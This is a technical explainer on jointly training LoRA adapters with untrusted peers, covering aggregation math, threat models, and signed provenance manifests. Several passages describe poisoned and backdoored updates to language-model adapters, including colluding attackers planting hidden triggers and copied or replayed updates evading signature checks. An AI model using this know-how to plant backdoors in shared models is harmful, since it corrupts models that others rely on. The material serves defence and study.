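# Training neural network adapters together with untrusted peers: how updates are signed, validated and aggregated

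## What peers exchange and what can go wrong

Fine-tuning is the further training of a general-purpose language model on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a task, a subject or a style of answer. The model is a chain of layers, and most of what it has learned is stored in weight matrices, the large tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of these numbers, which takes a lot of computing power even on one machine. It is harder still for people who pool their computers over the internet, because each participant has to repeatedly send changes as large as the model itself.

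An adapter avoids most of this traffic. The participants freeze the weights of the original model, called the base model, and train a small addition alongside some of its weight matrices. They send each other only the addition, which takes modest bandwidth, but each participant also lets numbers from strangers into a model they will later use.

### The adapter and its size

The usual design is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. When the layer receives an input x, it returns W₀x. LoRA adds a second path beside it. A thin matrix A, with r rows and k columns, squeezes x down to r numbers, and another thin matrix B, with d rows and r columns, spreads those r numbers back out to d. The layer then returns

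h = W₀x + BAx

so the change to the weight matrix is the product BA. A and B are the adapter's factors, and their product is the composed update. The inner dimension r is the rank, and it limits how rich the change can be, since everything the adapter contributes has to pass through r numbers. Hu and colleagues also multiply the change by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune the training when someone picks another rank. They start A at random values and B at zero, so the product is zero and the model behaves at first exactly like the base. (Some papers swap the letters or write AB. In what follows A is always the factor that meets the input first.)

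A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together, which is 128 times fewer. A whole adapter covers many matrices. FriendliAI's model card *AffectGPT Qwen2.5 7B LoRA epoch60* lists 40,370,176 numbers for a rank-16 adapter on seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 81 megabytes and the base model roughly 14 gigabytes. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting two attention matrices per layer at rank 4. Training memory fell much less, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because each machine still has to hold the base model.

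Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that an adapter can often learn enough despite its small size, since the data sets used after a model's initial training are small and it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a megabit or gigabit of data contains. The company's *lora primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, and that it works better when applied to all weight matrices than to the attention matrices alone. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even where the solutions might seem equivalent. This difference is a reason for care with the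 security literature, much of which rests on evidence from full-model training, because a check that detects a bad update there may miss one in an adapter.

### One round of joint training

Each round of joint training starts from a canonical adapter, the merged version that all peers accept. A peer (an independently operated machine) fetches that adapter, attaches it to its own copy of the base model, and trains for an agreed number of steps. It then submits the new factors or their difference from the old ones. Submissions are checked, at least for format and starting version, and those that pass are merged and published as the next canonical adapter.

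This works only if every peer uses exactly the same adapter on exactly the same base model. *CrowdTensor volunteer-training Beta and Draft Qwen2.5-7B GSM8K Campaign RFC*, a public proposal from an open-source volunteer project, pins the exact revision of both the model and the data. A commenter who tried the software submitted a result computed from version 0 of an adapter after the project had moved on to version 1, and the server refused it as stale. The same commenter loaded one saved adapter in 32-bit and 16-bit number formats on an identical base and got slightly different outputs, so peers with identical files can still end up running slightly different models.

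For the merge, the plainest rule is the weighted average that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If peer k trained on n_k examples and the participants together on n, then

new weights = Σ (n_k / n) × (weights from peer k)

Three peers with 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 examples get weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half. McMahan and colleagues designed the rule for federated learning, in which phones train whole models on data that stays on the device. They also showed why the common starting point matters by training pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaging each pair. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, its error on the full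 training set was clearly lower than that of either network.

FedAvg relies heavily on peers being honest. When the data stay private, nobody else can check a peer's reported example count, n_k, so a peer can gain influence by overstating it. The formula also doesn't limit how far one submission can shift the result. McMahan and colleagues left corrupted updates outside the scope of their work and noted that participants must still place some trust in the server. Adapters add another source of error because many systems average the A factors and the B factors separately, and the product of the two averages generally differs from the average of the products.

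### Who checks and who merges

Systems differ most in who carries out the second half of the round. In the simplest arrangement, a coordinator does, which is a server that hands out work, collects updates and merges them. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes adapter systems in which each peer uploads A and B, and the server checks and averages each factor separately, then sends the averaged pair back to everyone. A coordinator can also refuse participants. CrowdTensor controls enrolment, and two machines run by its maintainers seeded the first round of its live campaign. In a separate feasibility run of 256 training steps on school mathematics problems, the share of exact answers rose from 71.875% to 74.219%, but the uncertainty interval for the gain included zero, so the project claims no broad gain in ability. It also does not claim to be safe against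 hostile strangers.

Under open entry, anyone may join, and validators test the submitted updates and decide which ones count. The best evidence here comes from training full models rather than adapters. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) ran a scheme called Gauntlet on a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties maintain, and trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Each peer placed its pseudo-gradient, the total weight change it proposed, in its own online storage within a fixed time window. Validators scored five peers per round by how much each update lowered the model's prediction error, and checked a larger group with tests that needed less computation. Only the fifteen peers with the best running scores had their updates averaged into the model, with equal weight.

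*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used the same scheme to train a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), with 30 local training steps between exchanges. The model scored close to conventionally trained models of similar size. Open entry is therefore compatible with useful training at that scale, though a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the run could have withstood a determined attack.

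Two other full-model designs change when checks happen or who performs them. *Agora* (2026) does part of its checking when a machine joins. An authorizer can test the machine's memory and bandwidth and verify that it runs an unmodified build of the training software. *PoCQ* (2026) uses the previous block of the ledger to assign validators, so that no peer can influence who audits it.

Peers can also do without any central party and exchange adapters directly with their neighbours in a network. In the algorithm of Ghiasvand, Alizadeh and Pedarsani (2025), in *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, each peer trains locally, sends its A and B to its neighbours, and replaces its own factors with weighted averages of those it holds:

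A_i ← Σ q_ij A_j and B_i ← Σ q_ij B_j

where q_ij is the weight that peer i gives to peer j. On a ring, every peer has two neighbours. No single canonical adapter exists while this goes on. The copies differ, and Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the average squared gap between them shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds.

The proof covers only honest peers, and the algorithm has no checking step. If each peer on a ring gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, a bad peer supplies a third of each neighbour's next adapter, compared with a tenth if a coordinator averaged ten peers equally. Updates are also harder to test when the peers' copies of the model differ. In an early version of Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues let the copies partly diverge, and the validators could no longer easily tell whether a difference in error came from a peer's update or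 from the differences between copies.

### What a defender may assume

A safeguard works only under certain assumptions about the attacker, called a threat model. Much of the disagreement between papers on this subject comes from differences in their threat models, which vary in four ways.

One question is how many peers may be bad. A peer is called Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or a fault. Dong and colleagues let the attacker control some, but not all, of the clients, and stress that even a minority can bias the result over many rounds. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) tests with two or three bad clients among ten. Assuming such a limit makes sense where a coordinator knows its members. Where anyone can join, the limit applies to registrations, and one party can register many times (Sybil identities), so it may be impossible to establish that "at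 most a fifth are bad".

Attacks also differ in whether the malicious peers work together. Dong and colleagues describe an attack in which each malicious client acts alone. Dogani and colleagues treat coordination as more dangerous. They report that three attackers out of ten who planted the same hidden trigger reached a success rate of nearly 0.99 by the ninth round, while three who each planted a different trigger averaged 0.334 by the tenth. Collusion can also weaken defences that compare peers with each other, because several matching malicious updates can look like agreement.

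Privacy requirements can make updates harder to validate. In Gauntlet, the training text is public and each peer gets its own portion, so a validator can test whether an update helps most on the portion that the peer was supposed to use. A hospital that trains on patient records cannot share them for such a test. Updates themselves can also leak information about the data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the combined result. However, the coordinator then cannot inspect individual updates for attacks. Dogani and colleagues seek a compromise in which peers reveal the positions of their largest changes but hide the values.

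The last question is whether any party can be trusted. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) distinguishes a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn the clients' data, from one that may not carry out the computation correctly. It also allows the server to collude with some clients, provided at least two clients do not collude. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes in its main model that clients may collude but the server will not, because large, regulated organisations tend to run the servers. An extension allows the server to collude too, but still assumes that all colluders follow the protocol.

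A semi-honest server threatens the confidentiality of the data. Peers who plan to use the finished adapter have more to fear from a server that breaks the protocol, because it could publish something other than the merge it announced. Letting anyone join does not by itself remove this problem. In the Gauntlet run, the validator with the largest stake (tokens it stood to lose for misconduct) supplied both the list of accepted peers and the reference copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues describe this arrangement as a simplification.

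### Four test contributions

Any proposed safeguard can be tried against four kinds of submission.

- The broken update comes from a bug or from bad data, with no ill intent. The peer may have mislabelled its examples or started from an outdated adapter. Lidin and colleagues add that peers can also produce faulty updates in good-faith attempts to earn more.
- The copied update involves no work. A peer takes what another has uploaded and submits it as its own, or registers twice and sends the same numbers under both names. The numbers may be perfectly good, but the group pays for training that nobody did, and one contribution counts twice in the average.
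- The oversized update swamps the average. If nine honest updates have size 1 and a tenth has size 100, the tenth contributes 10 to a plain mean and the other nine at most 0.9 together. One inclusion can be enough, before any reputation score has time to fall.
- The hidden-trigger update is useful, correctly signed and carries a backdoor, that is, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. With two such clients out of ten, each poisoning 5% of its data, Dogani and colleagues saw the trigger's success rate approach 1.0 while accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady.

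A peer can introduce a hidden trigger without knowing it. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses the case where poisoned examples are scattered through the data of many clients, who then train on them as usual. Honest updates also differ because the peers' data differ (called heterogeneity in the literature), so an update that stands out may simply come from a peer with unusual and valuable data.

Anyone who runs such a system, or takes an adapter from it, therefore has five separate questions to answer. The first is who sent the update. A valid signature ties it to the holder of a key, but both the copied update and the hidden-trigger update can carry one. The second is how the peer made the update, including which adapter it started from, what data it used and how much work it actually did. A peer can follow the prescribed procedure exactly and still have trained on poisoned examples. The third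 is what the update does to the model, both on ordinary inputs and on rare ones that nobody thought to test. The fourth is how the updates combine and how far one of them can move the result. The fifth is who accepts the merged adapter as canonical, given that most peers took no part in the merge and must rely on the publisher's account of what went into it.

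## Why averaging low-rank factors is not averaging updates

Even if every peer is honest, trains correctly on good data and delivers its adapter intact, the coordinator can still merge the adapters incorrectly. Many systems average the A factors and the B factors separately, which generally does not produce the average of the peers' updates.

### The cross terms

Let N peers submit factors (B_i, A_i), and give each peer equal weight. If the peers had trained the full weight matrix, FedAvg would return the mean of their changes:

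target = (1/N) Σ B_i A_i

Papers usually list the separate averaging of A and B as FedIT (federated instruction tuning); "factor averaging" describes it better. Write B̄ and Ā for the two averages. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) multiplies out their product in full:

B̄Ā = (1/N²) (Σ B_i A_i + Σ_{i≠j} B_i A_j)

Averaging the factors separately gives each peer's own product, B_i A_i, a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N. The rest of the sum is cross terms that pair one peer's B with another peer's A, and nobody trained these pairs. With ten peers, each peer's own product has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10, and there are ninety cross terms. In the term B_i A_j, A_j reduces the input to r numbers in the way peer j learned, and B_i then maps them to the output as if A_i had produced them.

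Subtracting one expression from the other gives the error in a compact form:

target − B̄Ā = (1/N) Σ (B_i − B̄)(A_i − Ā)

The error therefore disappears if all peers hold the same A or all hold the same B. It tends to grow as the peers diverge in both factors. *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) measured the error on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model. It grew when peers trained longer between merges and shrank from one round to the next. *CFLoRA* (2026) stresses that the error compounds over rounds and slows convergence. Both can be true, since even shrinking errors add up if each round starts from the previous round's inexact result.

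### Equal updates with unlike factors

The simplest example uses single numbers as factors. Peer one holds (B, A) = (1, 1) and peer two holds (−1, −1). Both products BA are +1, so the peers have the same update and the merged update should also be +1. Averaging the factors separately gives B̄ = 0 and Ā = 0, so the merged update is 0.

Ordinary training in the next round cannot repair this, because both factors stay at zero. The gradient of each factor, which determines how training changes it, is proportional to the other factor. Factor averaging can also make the merged change too large. If the peers hold (2, ½) and (½, 2), both products are again 1, but each factor averages 1.25, so the merged change is 1.5625.

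The same thing happens at any rank. Take any invertible r by r matrix Q, multiply B by Q on the right and multiply A by its inverse on the left:

(BQ)(Q⁻¹A) = BA

Different pairs of factors can produce the same composed update. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, call such pairs gauge-equivalent. They consider this a more basic problem than the cross terms, because averaging the factors can give different results for the same set of updates, depending on how the peers factored them. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, similarly note that the composed update determines only the row space of A, which is the set of input directions that A responds to.

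The scalar example is extreme, because peers start each round from the same canonical factors and a few training steps are unlikely to take one of them to (1, 1) and another to (−1, −1). The shared start keeps the factors roughly comparable, much as it did for the networks that McMahan and colleagues averaged. A peer that rewrites its factors before sending them, for instance to compress them, can no longer rely on this. The mismatch between factors and updates also matters for security, because a server that inspects A and B separately, as in the systems that Dong and colleagues attack, does not inspect their product, which is the actual change to the model.

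### Keeping one factor in common

The error formula suggests a simple remedy, which is to stop the peers from differing in one of the factors. FFA-LoRA (for "freeze A") gives every peer the same random A and never trains it. Each peer trains only B, and the coordinator averages the B matrices:

(1/N) Σ B_i A = B̄A

The merge is exact, and peers send half as many numbers. But the adapter is less expressive, because its output can depend only on the r input directions chosen at random at the start.

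Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, calculate the error caused by freezing A for a linear model with a rank-1 adapter. If δ is the sine of the angle between the frozen direction and the correct one, the remaining error is roughly δ² times the squared size of the correct change, however long the peers train B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so δ is close to 1 and the adapter learns almost nothing. A higher rank helps because A then covers more directions. The limit still appeared at rank 16 on a small digit-recognition network, where FFA-LoRA stalled at about 55% accuracy, both with five peers holding two digits each and with ten holding one each.

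RoLoRA alternates between training the two factors. In one round, all peers keep the shared A fixed, train B, and average it. In the next, they keep the new B fixed, train A, and average that. Peers never differ in both factors at once, so every merge is exact, and they still send only half as much per round as they would with both factors. Each factor trains in only half of the rounds, but both eventually learn. In the linear model, RoLoRA approaches the correct change exponentially fast. That setting is narrow, but the version published at NeurIPS adds a convergence proof under general conditions. *CFLoRA* extends the idea with a shared mask that selects complementary parts of the two factors, which keeps the factor average exact and allows peers to have different ranks.

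### Keeping the exact mean

Peers can also train both factors freely if the coordinator doesn't have to return an adapter of the original size. FLoRA places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of each other, so multiplying the two stacked matrices gives the sum of the peers' own products, with no cross terms. Dividing one of the stacked matrices by N turns the sum into the mean. The same method works when peers use different ranks.

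The stack has rank Nr, so downloads grow with the number of peers. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with ten peers in which each peer uploads 0.78 million numbers and downloads 7.8 million. If the peers then trained the whole stack, its rank would multiply by N at each merge. With ten peers starting at rank 16, the rank would be 160 after the first merge and 1,600 after the second, and the third would reach the maximum rank of a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

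FLoRA prevents this growth by adding the merged product to the base weights and starting each round with fresh factors. *SeFoRA* (2026) notes that restarting may discard information from earlier rounds. Restarting also resets B to zero, so every round begins with a warm-up. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Nguyen and colleagues found that FLoRA needed 492 rounds to reach 95% of its final score, compared with 412 for factor averaging, although FLoRA's final score was higher.

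FedEx-LoRA, the method of Singhal and colleagues, avoids the restart. Peers continue from the averaged factors B̄ and Ā, and the coordinator adds the missing part, target − B̄Ā, to the frozen base weights, so the model equals the exact mean. In their tests on RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), the method averaged 84.39 over six language tasks, against 78.41 when each peer kept its own factors and 53.46 when all peers restarted from fresh ones. All three merges were exact, so the large differences come from the factors that the peers trained next. FedEx-LoRA can still leave peers with factors that don't train. In the scalar example, it correctly adds +1 to the base, but both trainable factors are still zero and stay there.

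Published estimates of how much data the correction adds differ widely. Singhal and colleagues call the overhead marginal and report that factor averaging sends between 92% and 98% as much data as the corrected method. But their totals include the initial download of the whole model and cover only five rounds. Nguyen and colleagues count 101.64 million numbers per round from the server, 130 times as many as for factor averaging. That count is consistent with a server that sends the correction as full matrices. Singhal and colleagues propose sending it as two thin matrices of rank at most Nr, which for ten peers would come to roughly 8.6 million numbers, including the averaged factors. With many peers, the overhead is therefore well above marginal but far below a factor of 130.

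FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA also alter the base model, so a new peer must download every correction since the first round as well as the original base and one small adapter.

### Fitting the mean back into a small adapter

The remaining methods return an adapter of limited rank. Since the mean of N adapters can have rank Nr, something usually has to go.

FlexLoRA forms the exact mean and compresses it by singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces and orders them by size. The server keeps the r largest. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) uses this method and gives the new factors as

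B = U_r √S_r and A = √S_r V_rᵀ

where S_r holds the r largest sizes, and U_r and V_r hold the matching output and input directions. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank r lies closer to the mean. The closest may still be far away. If ten peers learn entirely separate things of equal strength, the server keeps only a tenth of the total squared size.

Compression also takes time. In tests by Chen, Liu and Zhu, FlexLoRA took 70.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 for factor averaging. Much of that time goes into building the full matrix. *FraQ* (2026) avoids this by stacking the factors exactly, finding a small set of perpendicular directions that spans them, and compressing the update in those directions.

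FLoRA-NA ("nearly accurate"), which Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps the form of factor averaging but adjusts the weights. The server gives each peer u one weight P_u for its B and another, Q_u, for its A, and searches for the values that bring

(Σ P_u B_u)(Σ Q_u A_u)

as close as possible to the true mean. In the scalar example, weights of ½ and −½ on both factors give 1 × 1 = 1, which is exactly right. Downloads are no larger than for factor averaging, and the server has only 2N weights to find. However, a single weight can only flip or rescale a whole factor, and it cannot undo a general Q that mixes the columns of B.

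Nguyen and colleagues report that FLoRA-NA came about ten times closer to the true mean than SVD did, with normalised errors of 0.003 and 0.03 respectively. This is impossible at equal rank and in exact arithmetic, because truncated SVD already gives the closest approximation. They mention rounding errors as a weakness of SVD, but an independent replication would be welcome before anyone relies on the comparison.

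GLoRA, from Chen, Liu and Zhu, is designed so that the choice of Q cannot affect the result. The server first rewrites each B_i as U_i T_i, where the columns of U_i are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix U_i U_iᵀ depends only on which output directions the peer's update can reach, and Q drops out of it. The server averages these matrices, takes the R leading directions as a shared basis U, and expresses every update in that basis:

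Z_i = Uᵀ B_i A_i

The server then averages the Z_i and multiplies the mean by U to get the merged update. This equals the true mean with everything outside the shared basis removed. If R is at least the sum of the peers' ranks, nothing is removed. A smaller R saves the server time but discards the directions that the fewest peers share.

The choice of factors also matters when peers need adapters of different sizes. If a server sends a weaker machine only the first few columns of B and rows of A, what the machine receives depends on how the update was factored. *RBLA+* (2026) analyses this dependence and seeks a way to extract accurate smaller adapters from one compact aggregate. GLoRA orders the directions by size, then gives each peer a common core plus the directions that best match its own past updates.

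### How much the error costs

The comparisons below give accuracy in per cent, averaged where there are several tasks. The last column shows the method each team proposed.

| Source | Model and tasks | Peers and data | Factor averaging | FFA-LoRA | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Guo and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, five language tasks | 3, no shared examples | 88.2 | 87.5 | RoLoRA 88.3 |
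| Chen, Guo and colleagues | the same | 50, no shared examples | 70.7 | 76.5 | RoLoRA 85.8 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 3, random split | 56.9 | 56.4 | FedEx-LoRA 62.6 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, eight commonsense tasks | 3, random split | 83.6 | 77.4 | FedEx-LoRA 86.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, seven language tasks | 10, one common test set | 71.2 | 66.9 | FLoRA-NA 81.8 |
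| Chen, Liu and Zhu | RoBERTa-base, five language tests | 3, very uneven labels | 81.0 | 79.1 | GLoRA 81.9 |
| Chen, Liu and Zhu | the same | 3, moderately uneven labels | 88.4 | 86.7 | GLoRA 89.4 |

With three peers, averaging the factors often lowers the score by less than a point. The exception is an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, where the drop was larger. Each peer trained on its whole share of the data and the peers merged only once, so no later round could correct the error. On the mathematics test, ordinary training on the pooled data scored 62.8, and Singhal and colleagues' FedEx-LoRA method came close.

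Factor averaging seems to lower scores more as the number of peers grows. In the experiments of Chen, Guo and colleagues, adding peers also left each with fewer examples, which could lower scores by itself. But RoLoRA lost only about 2.5 points under the same split, so having fewer examples per peer cannot explain most of the drop under factor averaging.

Some of the largest gaps are hard to interpret because factor averaging scored far below chance. SST-2 and PIQA questions each have two possible answers, so a coin flip would score about 50. Nguyen and colleagues report that with 100 peers, factor averaging scored 26.57 on SST-2 and their own method scored 56.92. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with 50 peers and report 33.19 on PIQA for factor averaging, compared with 61.26 for RoLoRA. The low factor-averaging scores suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

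An exact merge isn't always better for training. Chen, Liu and Zhu also ran 50 peers with different ranks, half of them active in each round. FlexLoRA, which starts from the exact mean, averaged 85.8, while HetLoRA, which pads the smaller factors with zeros and averages the factors, averaged 87.6. GLoRA scored 88.3. A plausible explanation, from *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), is that merging accurately can conflict with giving peers factors that continue from the ones they were training. Rotating each peer's factors into alignment before averaging them is a compromise. *FedPA-LoRA* notes that this reduces the merging error but doesn't generally remove it.

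### Which quantities add up

Honest peers can tolerate some approximation, but standard rules for handling bad updates, such as taking a median or clipping oversized submissions, need a quantity that adds linearly, meaning that its plain mean is the correct merge when everyone is honest. The factors submitted for factor averaging do not have this property. Two honest peers who submit (1, 1) and (−1, −1) look like opposites, even though the product of the factors is 1 in both cases.

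FFA-LoRA is the simplest case, because all peers share A and their B matrices add linearly in every round. If the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between two B matrices equals the distance between the composed updates. Otherwise, multiplying by A enlarges some differences between B matrices and shrinks or removes others. In RoLoRA, peers send B in one round and A in the next. A size limit that suits B does not suit A, because the effect of a change in A depends on the current B.

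For FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA, the composed updates add linearly but the factors do not. The coordinator therefore has to apply a robust rule to the products, before it stacks them or splits off a correction. This is cheap for any rule that only compares peers and then assigns each a weight, because the similarity (inner product) of two composed updates follows from small matrices:

⟨B_i A_i, B_j A_j⟩ = trace[(B_iᵀ B_j)(A_j A_iᵀ)]

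Both brackets are r by r when the peers share a rank, so nobody has to build the full matrices. The coordinator can stack the reweighted updates as before. An entry-by-entry median needs the full matrices, and its result is generally not low-rank.

FlexLoRA works with the same linear quantity until it discards the smaller components, so a robust aggregation rule has to come before that compression. FLoRA-NA is less suited to robust aggregation because it solves for all the weights jointly, which means one altered submission can change every other peer's weight.

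In GLoRA, the Z_i add linearly once the shared basis is fixed, but the basis depends on every peer's submission. At equal rank and weight, a peer with a tiny update influences the basis as much as a peer with a large one. Chen, Liu and Zhu suggest accounting for update size as a future improvement. If some peers are dishonest, limiting the size of updates would not stop them from steering the basis.

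## What a signature and a provenance record prove

Before merging files from untrusted peers, a coordinator must check that each file is intact, comes from an enrolled peer, and fits the current base model and round. A digital signature shows whether the file is intact and which key signed it. The remaining checks depend on the provenance record, a statement that the peer signs along with the weights.

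### From a hash to a signature

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, so 32 bytes are enough to reliably identify an 81-megabyte adapter.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) publishes the first 16 hexadecimal digits of the digest for each public Llama 3.1 adapter it examined, so that others can find the same files even if an owner later replaces them. Sixteen digits are enough to catch accidental changes, but a hostile peer who tried a few billion variants would have a good chance of finding two files that share the same 16 digits.

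Anyone can compute a digest, so it says nothing about the sender. A signature scheme adds that link with a pair of keys: the peer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, specify one such scheme, Ed25519. The private key is 32 random bytes. The signer hashes it to 64 bytes, turns the first half into a secret number s, and keeps the second half for later. The public key is

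P = sG

where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and sG means G added to itself s times. Computing P from s is quick. Going back from P to s would take roughly 2¹²⁸ operations on an ordinary computer, although a large enough quantum computer could do it. To sign a message M, the signer computes

r = hash(second half of the hashed key, M) and R = rG

k = hash(R, P, M) and S = r + ks

with S reduced modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (R, S), which takes up 64 bytes. Anyone who has P and M can recompute k and check that

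SG = R + kP

The two sides match because SG = rG + ksG. If one character of M changes, so does k, and the equation fails. Nobody knows a practical way to find an S that satisfies the equation without knowing s.

### Signing one adapter

In practice, a peer signs a short list, called a manifest, instead of the weights themselves.

1. The peer saves the adapter as two files. One holds the weights, and the other is a small configuration file with the name of the base model, the rank and the scaling.
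2. It computes the digest of each file and writes both into the manifest, in a fixed order and layout. The same entries with one extra space would be a different message.
3. It signs the manifest and uploads both files, the manifest and the signature.
4. The coordinator looks up the peer's public key in its list of members and checks the signature on the manifest.
5. The coordinator hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. It loads the weights only if everything matches.

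*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends repeating the last check just before the software loads the model into memory, because someone could replace a file on disk after the download.

Signing digests has one small drawback. Josefsson and Liusvaara point out that plain Ed25519 stays secure even if someone learns to find two inputs with the same hash. Signing a manifest of digests loses this protection, because a peer who could build two adapters with the same SHA-256 digest could sign the manifest for one and deliver the other.

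If all the checks pass, the bytes have not changed since they were signed, and the signer held a particular private key. To identify the key's owner, the coordinator also needs an outside link between key and person, such as an enrolment procedure or a certificate from a party it trusts.

A valid signature also doesn't mean that the adapter is any good. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest publisher of compressed models can validly sign a copy that contains a backdoor. A copied update also passes the signature check once the copier signs it with its own key, so the signature shows who vouches for the file, which may not be the peer that trained it.

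### What to sign with the weights

The weights are of little use without the settings that determine how to apply them. If the signed manifest doesn't cover these settings, anyone who handles the files can change them without invalidating the signature, and a peer can later dispute what it submitted.

| Signed field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Base-model revision | The coordinator adds the adapter to a different base |
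| Parent adapter | An update to an old or rival version enters the merge |
| Run and round number | Anyone can submit an old update again |
| Rank and scaling | The receiver applies the change at the wrong strength |
| Target layers | Factors attach to the wrong matrices of the same shape |
| Training settings | Nobody can repeat the work or compare it with the agreed amount |
| Data identifier | Validators test the update against the wrong data |

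The best evidence on missing links between adapters and their base models comes from public adapters. Aharon and colleagues tested 80 randomly chosen adapters, checking whether each one's configuration file named the right base and whether the total size of its change exceeded a small threshold. Only 7.5% passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% had a base mismatch.

One hub page listed an adapter for Llama 3.1, but the adapter's configuration file named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues included it in a simple four-adapter merge, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 21.7 points. With a suitable adapter in its place, the score fell by 9.2 points. Peers who all run the same training software should make this mistake less often than people who upload adapters independently.

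Aharon and colleagues compare the names of base models, which is a good first check. Comparing digests of the models' files is stricter, because an owner can replace the files under an existing name. It can also identify identical weights that two sites host under different names.

The scaling settings need the same protection. Some adapters multiply BA by α/r and others by α/√r. With α = 32 and r = 16, these factors are 2 and 8, so a receiver who uses the wrong rule applies the change at a quarter or four times its intended strength. These settings are usually stored in the configuration file, so a signature on the weights file alone does not cover them.

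The parent matters most when peers send the difference between their new factors and the old ones. Suppose again that each factor is a single number, and that the signed difference adds 1 to B and leaves A unchanged. If the parent is (B, A) = (1, 1), the product rises from 1 to 2. If the parent is (1, 3), the same signed file raises the product from 3 to 6, which is three times the increase.

All of these entries are still claims by the peer. CoSAI builds its scheme around this limitation and attaches a named identity to every claim. The receiver decides whom to trust, and can trust a signer less after finding that one of its claims was false. A peer that signs a claim to have trained for 30 steps on a certain portion of the data is accountable for that claim, but the receiver needs other evidence that the training took place.

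One way to check a record is to repeat the process it describes, which works only if the record is complete. Liu and Tsai studied this for compressed full models, not adapters. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded the software environment used to produce the file. Four repositories disclosed their other inputs, but the published information was not enough to recreate any of the main compressed files. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, one of which was a compiler option that affects rounding, 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and 5 of 8 on ARM processors. Such details matter at many more steps in training, so a record would probably need to be even more detailed for someone to repeat an adapter's training exactly.

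### Old, stale and conflicting updates

A signature does not expire, so an update from round 3 still passes the signature check in round 40, and anyone who kept a copy can send it again. This replay can be prevented by putting the run and round number in the manifest and accepting only one update per key in each round. Ed25519 also has a variant that mixes a label of up to 255 bytes into the signature. In Josefsson and Liusvaara's examples, the same key signs the same 16 bytes under the labels "foo" and "bar", and the two signatures look unrelated. If each training run uses its own name as the label, an update signed for one run fails the check in another.

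The original peer can still sign its old weights again with a new round number. If the weights are unchanged, the coordinator can catch this by keeping the digests of past submissions. But as the last section showed, many pairs of factors B and A give the same product, so a peer can change the factors, and therefore the digest, without changing the update. A peer can disguise a copy of another peer's work in the same way. To detect either, the coordinator has to compare the products BA.

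A peer can also do honest work on an outdated parent and submit a stale update. The CrowdTensor server caught one by its version number, which is enough while a single server numbers the versions. If a network splits and both halves publish a "version 5", only the parent's digest identifies which one the peer used.

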